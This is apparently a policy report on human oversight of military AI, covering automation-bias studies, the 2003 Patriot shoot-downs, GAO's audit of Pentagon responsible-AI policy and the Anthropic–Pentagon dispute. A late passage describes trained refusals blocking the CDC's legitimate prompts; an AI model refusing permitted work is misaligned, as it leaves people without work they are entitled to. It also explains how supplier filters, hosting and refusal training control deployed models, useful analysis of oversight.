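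## Can the people who supervise these systems exercise real judgement?

For now, governments mostly rely on a person to approve each strike or stop a bad one, and that person can do this only under certain conditions.

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence and reach a different conclusion from the system's. Some of that evidence must come from outside the system. The reviewer must also know what mistakes the system tends to make and how often, have the authority to refuse, and be able to refuse without suffering for it.

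ARI draws a similar but shorter list from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems. Operators must understand the targeting system, understand the situation and be able to scrutinise what the machine tells them. The list omits the consequences of refusing a target, which can be just as important. An officer who rejects a sound target may have to explain why an enemy launcher escaped, while one who approves a bad target can blame the software. Research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, whose own experiment appears below, also finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and when a person is on the loop, inaction lets the weapon fire.

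### How often do people follow bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's good advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background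 and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. The task was also too hard for many participants. On average, participants identified 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

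For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are of all easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

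The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet their analysis covers 1,592 rounds, which is about the total number that included AI advice (702 people did five easier rounds each, with advice in about 45 per cent of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds). The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, so some people who kept a correct answer may have been counted as rejecting advice.

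The cadets seem less prone to automation bias, though the reason is unclear. They were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public. They also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, but they acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused it. The cadets still followed about one in twelve wrong recommendations.

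Real reviewers might do worse than the participants in both experiments, who committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer reviewing a proposed target usually sees the software's answer first. The cadets' survey also took only about 12 minutes, so they had little time to become bored or complacent. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied, so very reliable software may encourage complacency. But officers might take more care when lives depend on the answer.

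### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself but got no reply, probably because of a power fault that the Tornado's crew did not know about. The Patriot crew launched a missile, killing both men in the aircraft.

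The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. They had about a minute to decide, but lacked much of the training and information they needed. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the crew needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

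ARI puts the time available at less than ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure of a minute is more reliable, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. The longer figure also makes the case more worrying, because it means that even a minute was not enough.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened after the Tornado's loss. Commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot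 was killed. The officer had either forgotten or never known that making a launcher ready in automatic mode would let it fire.

Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naively and preparing its crews badly. Ding (2024) puts more weight on the choices senior procurement officials and contractors made about the software, but accepts that human error played a part. The Tornado case supports both views, since a more sceptical crew might have waited and tighter criteria might have prevented the false alarm.

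The Pentagon already required "positive human control" of such systems. Hawley writes that this could mean "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station". After the shoot-downs, the commanding general at the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay reliably alert in those conditions.

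People can also fail by disregarding a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, writing that its crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of Iran Air 655 as an airliner. But the Navy's inquiry found that the crew had misread the data. If they did not know what the system was showing, trusting it more would not have helped.

### Two hypothetical calculations

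A headquarters with ten reviewers on duty round the clock has 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 14.4 minutes. If it proposes 10,000, each gets 86 seconds, even if the reviewers never take a break or discuss a case. To give each target 14.4 minutes again, the headquarters would need 100 reviewers on duty at once, or at least 300 people working eight-hour shifts. Israeli officers described spending 20 seconds per target in Gaza. At that rate, the ten reviewers could get through 43,200 targets a day.

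The second is about accuracy. Suppose software scans 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are lawful targets. It finds 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. That produces 900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flags are right. The maker could still truthfully advertise the software as 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 95,000 of the 100,000 people correctly. As with troop carriers in civilian traffic, most flags are wrong because the people who are not lawful targets far outnumber those who are, here by 99 to 1.

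If reviewers remove half the false flags and keep every correct one, 27 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. The table compares this with other ways of improving the list.

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: software alone | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Reviewers catch half the false flags | 900 | 2,475 | 27% |
| Independent second reviewers catch half of those left | 900 | About 1,238 | 42% |
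| No review, but the software scans only 10,000 people, including the same 1,000 lawful targets | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| No review, but the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the others instead of 5% | 900 | 99 | 90% |

Reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of the false flags for 90 per cent of the list to be correct. If the ten reviewers had to check all 5,850 flags in a day, they would have about two and a half minutes for each. Real error rates may be very different, but when lawful targets are rare, a commander can often do more good by narrowing the search than by adding reviewers.

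### Training, warnings and second opinions

Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the Army's experience with Patriot is less encouraging. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shoot-downs to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer and that operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

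Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases instead of repeating drills. Target reviewers could do this during their normal work. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could likewise insert known errors into its queue of proposed targets, provided that no fake target could reach a launcher. It could then measure the share of false flags its reviewers catch, which is only an assumption in the calculation above.

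In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when they were told that testing was still under way. The researchers see this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were relying on a label that had no bearing on the accuracy of the advice. Trusting such a label is normally sensible, so a ministry must make sure it is true.

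A confidence score is least dependable when conditions differ from those in the training data. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition was at first trained only on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. ARI wants suppliers to provide a "model card" before they win a contract, listing the training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. A reviewer with two minutes may learn more from a single figure, such as how many of the last hundred similar flags proved correct. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

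A second reviewer helps if the two opinions are independent. If both people rely on the same outdated record, they will probably make the same mistake. The second reviewer should therefore use different evidence and reach a view before seeing the software's or the first reviewer's conclusion. If the headquarters hires nobody extra, each reviewer has half as long to examine each case. The same research finds that the best designs encourage people to check the machine's output for themselves.

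A cap on tempo would directly address the shortage of time, though it could not ensure that reviewers used the time well. If a commander required 15 minutes of review for each target, ten reviewers could clear at most 960 a day, and a force that wanted to attack more would need more reviewers. For bridges and other fixed sites, the cap need not hinder attacks much, because staff can do most of the checking weeks ahead and confirm shortly before the strike that nothing has changed. With a rocket launcher that is about to move, the same rule might mean losing the target.

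None of these measures protects a reviewer who refuses to approve a target. A ministry could require as much paperwork to approve a target as to refuse one, and judge reviewers by the quality of their decisions instead of the number of targets they approve.

### Would five seconds be enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require by law that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

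The five-second figure rests partly on a 2017 laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. ARI writes that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Recognising nearby traffic is probably easier than deciding whether a vehicle is a troop carrier or an ambulance, so the study does not show that five seconds is enough for a decision to kill.

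ARI's own argument also undermines its five-second minimum, because it says an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. The rule would not have saved the Tornado, since the Patriot crew that shot it down had about a minute, and the exemption for urgent defence might well cover Patriot. The rule would also do little to restrain target-selection software, since ten reviewers spending five seconds on each proposal could approve 172,800 a day.

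The proposal is valuable mainly because it would make human approval the legal default, so commanders would have to justify removing it. ARI accepts that five seconds does not guarantee meaningful oversight, and that operators also need training, good displays and superiors who expect them to question the machine.

### When waiting costs lives

In missile defence, a delay of a few seconds can be fatal. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because of a software timing error, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A person who hesitated too long could cause the same result. Hawley has criticised Patriot, but he holds that defending against large numbers of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation.

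The Army's experience in 2003 also shows that too much caution can stop a weapon from doing its job. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, and Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so the order led to no losses.

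Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that human intervention can increase the danger. For example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more safely. Engineers can test thousands of similar launches, whereas a battery in a war may meet a combination of faults that nobody has tested. The example supports automation where tests closely match the conditions of use.

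When there is no time to judge each shot, people have to exercise judgement before the attack begins. They can decide when to switch on automatic mode, which kinds of track may trigger a launch and where friendly aircraft should fly. The officers who make those decisions should answer for them. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria for identifying a missile should have been much tighter, and that planning around the Patriot batteries might have given the Tornado a different route home. Neither change would have given the crew less time to fire at a real missile.

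## Do defence ministries carry out their own safeguards?

Officers can set sound criteria for a weapon only if their ministry has tested it, trained its crews and passed on what the tests found. The best public evidence on whether the Pentagon does this work for AI comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon's Responsible AI policy. Most of the projects GAO asked about had begun to apply the policy, but the office in charge of it was understaffed, and the Pentagon had left much of its plan unfinished.

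### Five principles, six tenets and a memo

In February 2020 the US defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. Staff must use appropriate judgement, remain responsible for what a system does, and try to limit unintended bias. They must also understand the system well enough to audit it, test it for defined uses, and be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch it off. In May 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memo with six "foundational tenets" on how the department should organise itself to meet the principles. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to particular offices.

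The tenets have less force than a department instruction would. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the document is "not a department instruction" but a memo signalling what should be done, according to KJZZ. An instruction is one of the Pentagon's official standing rules. It assigns specific duties to named offices, stays in force until cancelled, and gives inspectors a text to audit against. A deputy secretary's memo is still an order to subordinates, but later leaders can neglect it without repealing it.

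This matters less for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 incorporates the five principles and adds its own testing rules. But for the targeting software and cyber agents that the directive does not cover, both the principles and the tenets depend on memos.

### Ten projects out of at least 378

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the GAO report, lists them as the five armed services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* describes some of the projects. The Army wants sensors on a new fighting vehicle to spot and track drones. The Marine Corps is testing software agents that would help small units make decisions when cut off from headquarters, and Cyber Command is building agents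 that combine data from different sources in one display.

The table lists GAO's findings next to the tenets they relate to. Most of the survey answers come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Tenet | What the department should do | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set up oversight bodies and procedures | Nine of ten had set up oversight bodies or begun to; seven had taken steps towards oversight activities |
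| Warfighter trust | Train users, test systems and monitor them in use | Seven said the system's outputs would be monitored continuously after fielding; three did not know |
| Product lifecycle | Manage risk from design onwards | Six had identified risks in operational use; four had not |
| Requirements | Write responsible AI into what a system must do | Four reported requirements that were not aligned with the tenets |
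| Ecosystem | Work with companies, universities and allies | The Air Force said suppliers' own models lacked transparency |
| Workforce | Recruit and train people who understand AI | The central office had filled three of ten posts |

The answer about requirements is the most worrying. In military procurement, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do. Contractors build to it, and testers measure the result against it. If nobody had required the munition in the ambulance case to tell ambulances from troop carriers in the rain, a tester who found that it couldn't would have had no agreed standard by which to fail it. EconoTimes reports that the four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the tenets. KJZZ's wording, that the requirements weren't "aligned" with the tenets, is weaker, and some of the four projects might still have had a few suitable ones.

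The three officials who did not know about monitoring may have been working on systems that were years from use. Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage and that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. This is a reasonable defence, but monitoring is easiest to plan for at an early stage, because it depends on logs that engineers have to build into the system.

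The answers about risk are harder to interpret. KJZZ emphasises the six officials whose teams had found risks, but those teams had at least looked for them. The other four teams may have looked and found none, or may not have started looking. On governance, judging by the numbers, at least two components had begun to create an oversight body without taking any steps to assign it work.

Ten cases cannot represent the whole department, as GAO cautions. The Pentagon's digital and AI office had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn its ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The officials were describing their own projects, so their answers may be too favourable. They also answered before the Pentagon adopted its "AI-first" strategy in January 2026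 and before the war with Iran, so practice may since have improved or worsened.

### Three people in an office for ten

GAO found that the department's Responsible AI Division was short of staff, a finding that does not depend on the sample. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which sets AI policy for the whole department. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for responsible AI work, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured.

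Each service or agency is supposed to apply the policy to its own projects, so those three people do not have to examine all 378. The central office supplies guidance and training. This division of labour is sensible, but it requires somebody in the central office who can answer questions. The Marine Corps told GAO that the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most sensitive work takes place, and a battalion's software team can't fix that by itself.

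The department also has a forum for such problems, the Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and contributing to government-wide advice on AI risk. Those tasks were also safety work, so the lapse looks more like a shortage of people than a decision to drop the policy. Officials from four components said that collaboration would have helped to solve problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning how others had set up their oversight. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the council still has no charter setting out its job or how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

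In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pentagon published its plan, 29 of the 64 lines of effort (45 per cent) were incomplete. The figure comes from the office's own records, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the shortfall. But it doesn't show how much work remains, because it counts every task equally. One of the first tasks the department completed was for components to name or hire people to lead the work, which is much easier than building a testing system.

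### Fewer testers and fewer specialists in civilian harm

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to oversee realistic weapons tests independently of the armed services. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The Pentagon said the office had duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The latest budget request would cut its funding further.

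Software increases the need for testing, because each update can change how a weapon behaves. There may well have been some duplication, but a smaller testing office will have to choose which updates to examine. Its reports are also one of the few ways Congress learns that a weapon does not work as its makers claim.

The teams that worked to prevent civilian harm had much stronger legal backing than the responsible-AI tenets. A department instruction of December 2023 set out their duties, and a year earlier Congress had written the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. Hegseth still made the cuts that left few specialists to check targets in Iran. An instruction or statute can keep an office in existence, but a minister can leave it almost empty unless the law also sets a minimum staff and requires commanders to consult it.

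Outsiders know even less about the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has not published how many weapons have gone through it. The annual reports to Congress on autonomous weapons may include the number, but Congress would also need the number of exemptions and waivers to interpret it. A total of zero, for example, could mean that nobody has proposed a weapon that needs the review, or that officials have classed every candidate as exempt. The Pentagon could publish all three figures without identifying any weapon.

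### Ten days for the lawyers

International law leaves each state to decide how to carry out a weapons review. In the United States, lawyers for the military service buying the weapon usually write the review, and in Britain a small team at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre does. Neither country routinely publishes the results, so outsiders have to judge the process mainly by how much time and information the reviewers get.

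Hegseth's September memo generally gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. That may be ample for a radio jammer similar to one already in service. A gun whose software has to distinguish drones from light aircraft would be harder to review in that time, because the lawyer needs trial results from different kinds of weather and an engineer to explain them. A lawyer could insist that the ten days start only when those results arrive. But Vincent reports that a corrected copy of the memo, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. This may discourage lawyers from insisting on the later start.

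ExecutiveGov reports that non-weapon equipment, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. This is reasonable for a microphone that only raises an alarm. But if a sensor sends data to a gun, an error in the sensor can cause the gun to shoot down the wrong aircraft, and a review of the gun alone might miss that error.

Officials must also use approvals that another service or agency has already given for the same equipment or purpose. This saves time and spreads useful test data, but it can also spread mistakes. If the first reviewer misses a fault and 40 bases rely on that review, all 40 will have the fault.

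The corrected copy also has components send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The earlier version named a deputy general counsel instead, and said that official would also help coordinate a review before fielding. The new version drops the line about coordination. The Pentagon did not explain the change to Vincent. It may only correct an error about which office does what, and the general counsel still receives every review. But the reviews now pass through a task force whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use quickly.

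The memo does contain some protections. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, it does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. It also states that delivering a system is a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

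The counter-drone memo also shows that an author can choose to give a memo considerable force. It requires every obstacle to approval to have a named owner, a deadline and an escalation route. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify the defence secretary's office. Nobody has reported a similar requirement to notify for projects whose requirements ignore the responsible-AI tenets. Hegseth gave the digital and AI office 30 days to set up a single process for approving counter-drone systems' access to military networks, when nearly half of the responsible-AI plan was unfinished.

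### The ministry's case for speed

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth complained that Pentagon committees take months or years, and said that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesman for the counter-drone task force who described Hegseth's counter-drone memo as "treating administrative delay as risk". On drones he can point to a specific threat, since unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms.

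This argument is persuasive for much of what the memo covers. Two of the memo's four targets are the permissions needed to use radio frequencies and to connect to military networks. Radio interference and computer security are real concerns, but neither check is about whom a weapon might hit, and leaving a form unread for three months does not make a base safer.

The argument is weaker for checks that find dangerous faults. Suppose a 60-day review finds a serious fault in one system in ten. Skipping the review puts all ten into service 60 days earlier, but one of them has a fault that may last for years. Whether this is worth it depends on how bad the fault is and how urgently troops need the other nine. To judge that, the ministry would need to know how often its reviews find such faults, and it publishes no figure.

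Officials also defend the Pentagon's decision in August 2025 to place its AI office under its technology chief. Some analysts had warned that moving the office down a level would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's senior officials, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work faster and concentrate on delivering AI to the forces. He may be right about delivery, but officials also told GAO that they had left the responsible-AI posts empty because of the restructuring.

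GAO does not dispute the goal of faster adoption. It argues, as the Pentagon did in its 2022 plan, that soldiers will take up a system more readily if they have good reason to trust it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI". That is true of most testing, because a seeker that attacks ambulances also wastes munitions. It is less true of safeguards that limit what a force can do in battle, such as a cap on the number of targets per day. Protecting civilians then means giving up some speed, and an appeal to effectiveness will not settle whether a commander should do so.

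### Who checks the ministry?

GAO can examine a department and make recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. The Pentagon agreed by email to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. KJZZ notes that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short to draw conclusions from. The Pentagon could also claim to have addressed the staffing needs without filling all seven vacancies.

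The Pentagon has carried out one of GAO's earlier recommendations but not another. GAO had asked for a timetable for identifying which employees make up the department's AI workforce. According to GAO, the Pentagon partly agreed, promised in August 2024 to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026, and said it needed more money. It had sent no further information by September 2025, and the recommendation was still open in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the department to act. GAO had also recommended keeping the AI strategy up to date, and it accepted the Pentagon's March 2024 guidance, which provides for an annual review, as sufficient. That recommendation required a document, whereas identifying the workforce requires money and staff. Similarly, the survey of ten projects found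 that more components had begun to set up oversight bodies than had begun to plan what those bodies would do.

The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that the two documents defining the powers of the Pentagon's AI office were still drafts in June 2024, two years after the office became fully operational. As a result, other parts of the department were unclear about what the office was responsible for. The Pentagon has since issued the directive establishing the office. Inspectors general can see records that outsiders cannot, but their independence is limited. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

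Congress has stronger powers but uses them slowly. A Senate committee requested the GAO report in its own report on the defence bill for 2025, and the audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. In a letter of 21 September 2026, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons said they were concerned that agencies had put "acceleration" and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would turn policy into law, but the two chambers were still negotiating it when Defense Daily last reported on it.

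British parliamentarians have reached similar conclusions from less evidence. A House of Lords committee reported in December 2023 that the government's practice had not matched its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" with military AI. The Ministry of Defence issued its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, the following year. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and reality, but its main concern was that the forces were adopting AI too slowly and lacked the necessary skills. There appears to be no public British audit, comparable to GAO's survey, of whether individual projects follow JSP 936.

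A Dutch inquiry shows how much even a well-placed investigator depends on the ministry for evidence. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. AI played no known part. An independent commission reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied on intelligence from its allies that it could not properly check, and that the defence ministry had kept parliament poorly informed. The ministry had told the commission that the aircraft's video of the strike no longer existed, but found it a few weeks after the report was published.

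## Who sets the conditions when a company owns the system?

When a ministry buys an AI model, a company has already trained it and added its own safeguards. The company may also want a say in how soldiers use it. Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed that question in two American courts in 2026, and one court ruled for the company while the other ruled for the government.

### How a supplier can limit use

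The simplest limit is a contract or usage policy in which the customer agrees not to use the model for certain purposes. If the supplier discovers a breach, it can end the contract or sue. Engineers can also train a model to refuse some requests, and this limit stays in the model wherever the customer installs it. Filters, often called classifiers, are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them.

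A company's control after the sale depends on who hosts the model. A company that runs the model on servers it controls can monitor its use, change the filters or cut off access. If the customer holds a fixed copy, the company can only change the next version, which the customer can test and reject.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how this worked for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, describes the deal the company reached with the Pentagon in February.

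| Means of control | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and weapons |
| Training | Some safety training | Only models with safety training |
| Filters | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot block anything | OpenAI runs and updates its own |
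| Hosting | Partner platforms; Anthropic cannot view prompts or change or shut down a deployed model | Cloud only |
| People | Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Security-cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop" |

According to these accounts, OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic relied on a written promise and could not directly see whether the Pentagon kept it.

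Trained refusals can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Even a low refusal rate can matter to a busy headquarters. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 500 and staff send it 2,000 a day, it will wrongly refuse about four a day, and staff will need another way to do that work.

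### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with those limits in force, after 18 months of vetting.

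The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

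Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today". He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The objection to weapons rests on technical knowledge and could lapse as models improve. The objection to surveillance is mostly a political judgment about what a government should be allowed to do, on which a software company has no special authority.

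The Pentagon said Anthropic wanted a role in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policies, and Anthropic says operational decisions belong to the military. But if Michael's account is right, the company would have decided some urgent cases by telephone. A commander could reasonably object to that, even if Anthropic offered it as a concession.

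### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

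Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no legal power to impose a ban that broad.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. Michael justified it in a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

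### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on 9 March, because each statute had to be challenged in a different court. The statute at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and misapplied the statute.

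Lin's decision relied heavily on how Claude Gov works. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before use. The government did not rebut this evidence. Lin also noted that officials had kept discussing uses for Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which is hard to reconcile with believing that the company was a saboteur. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

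The Washington case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk to include acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

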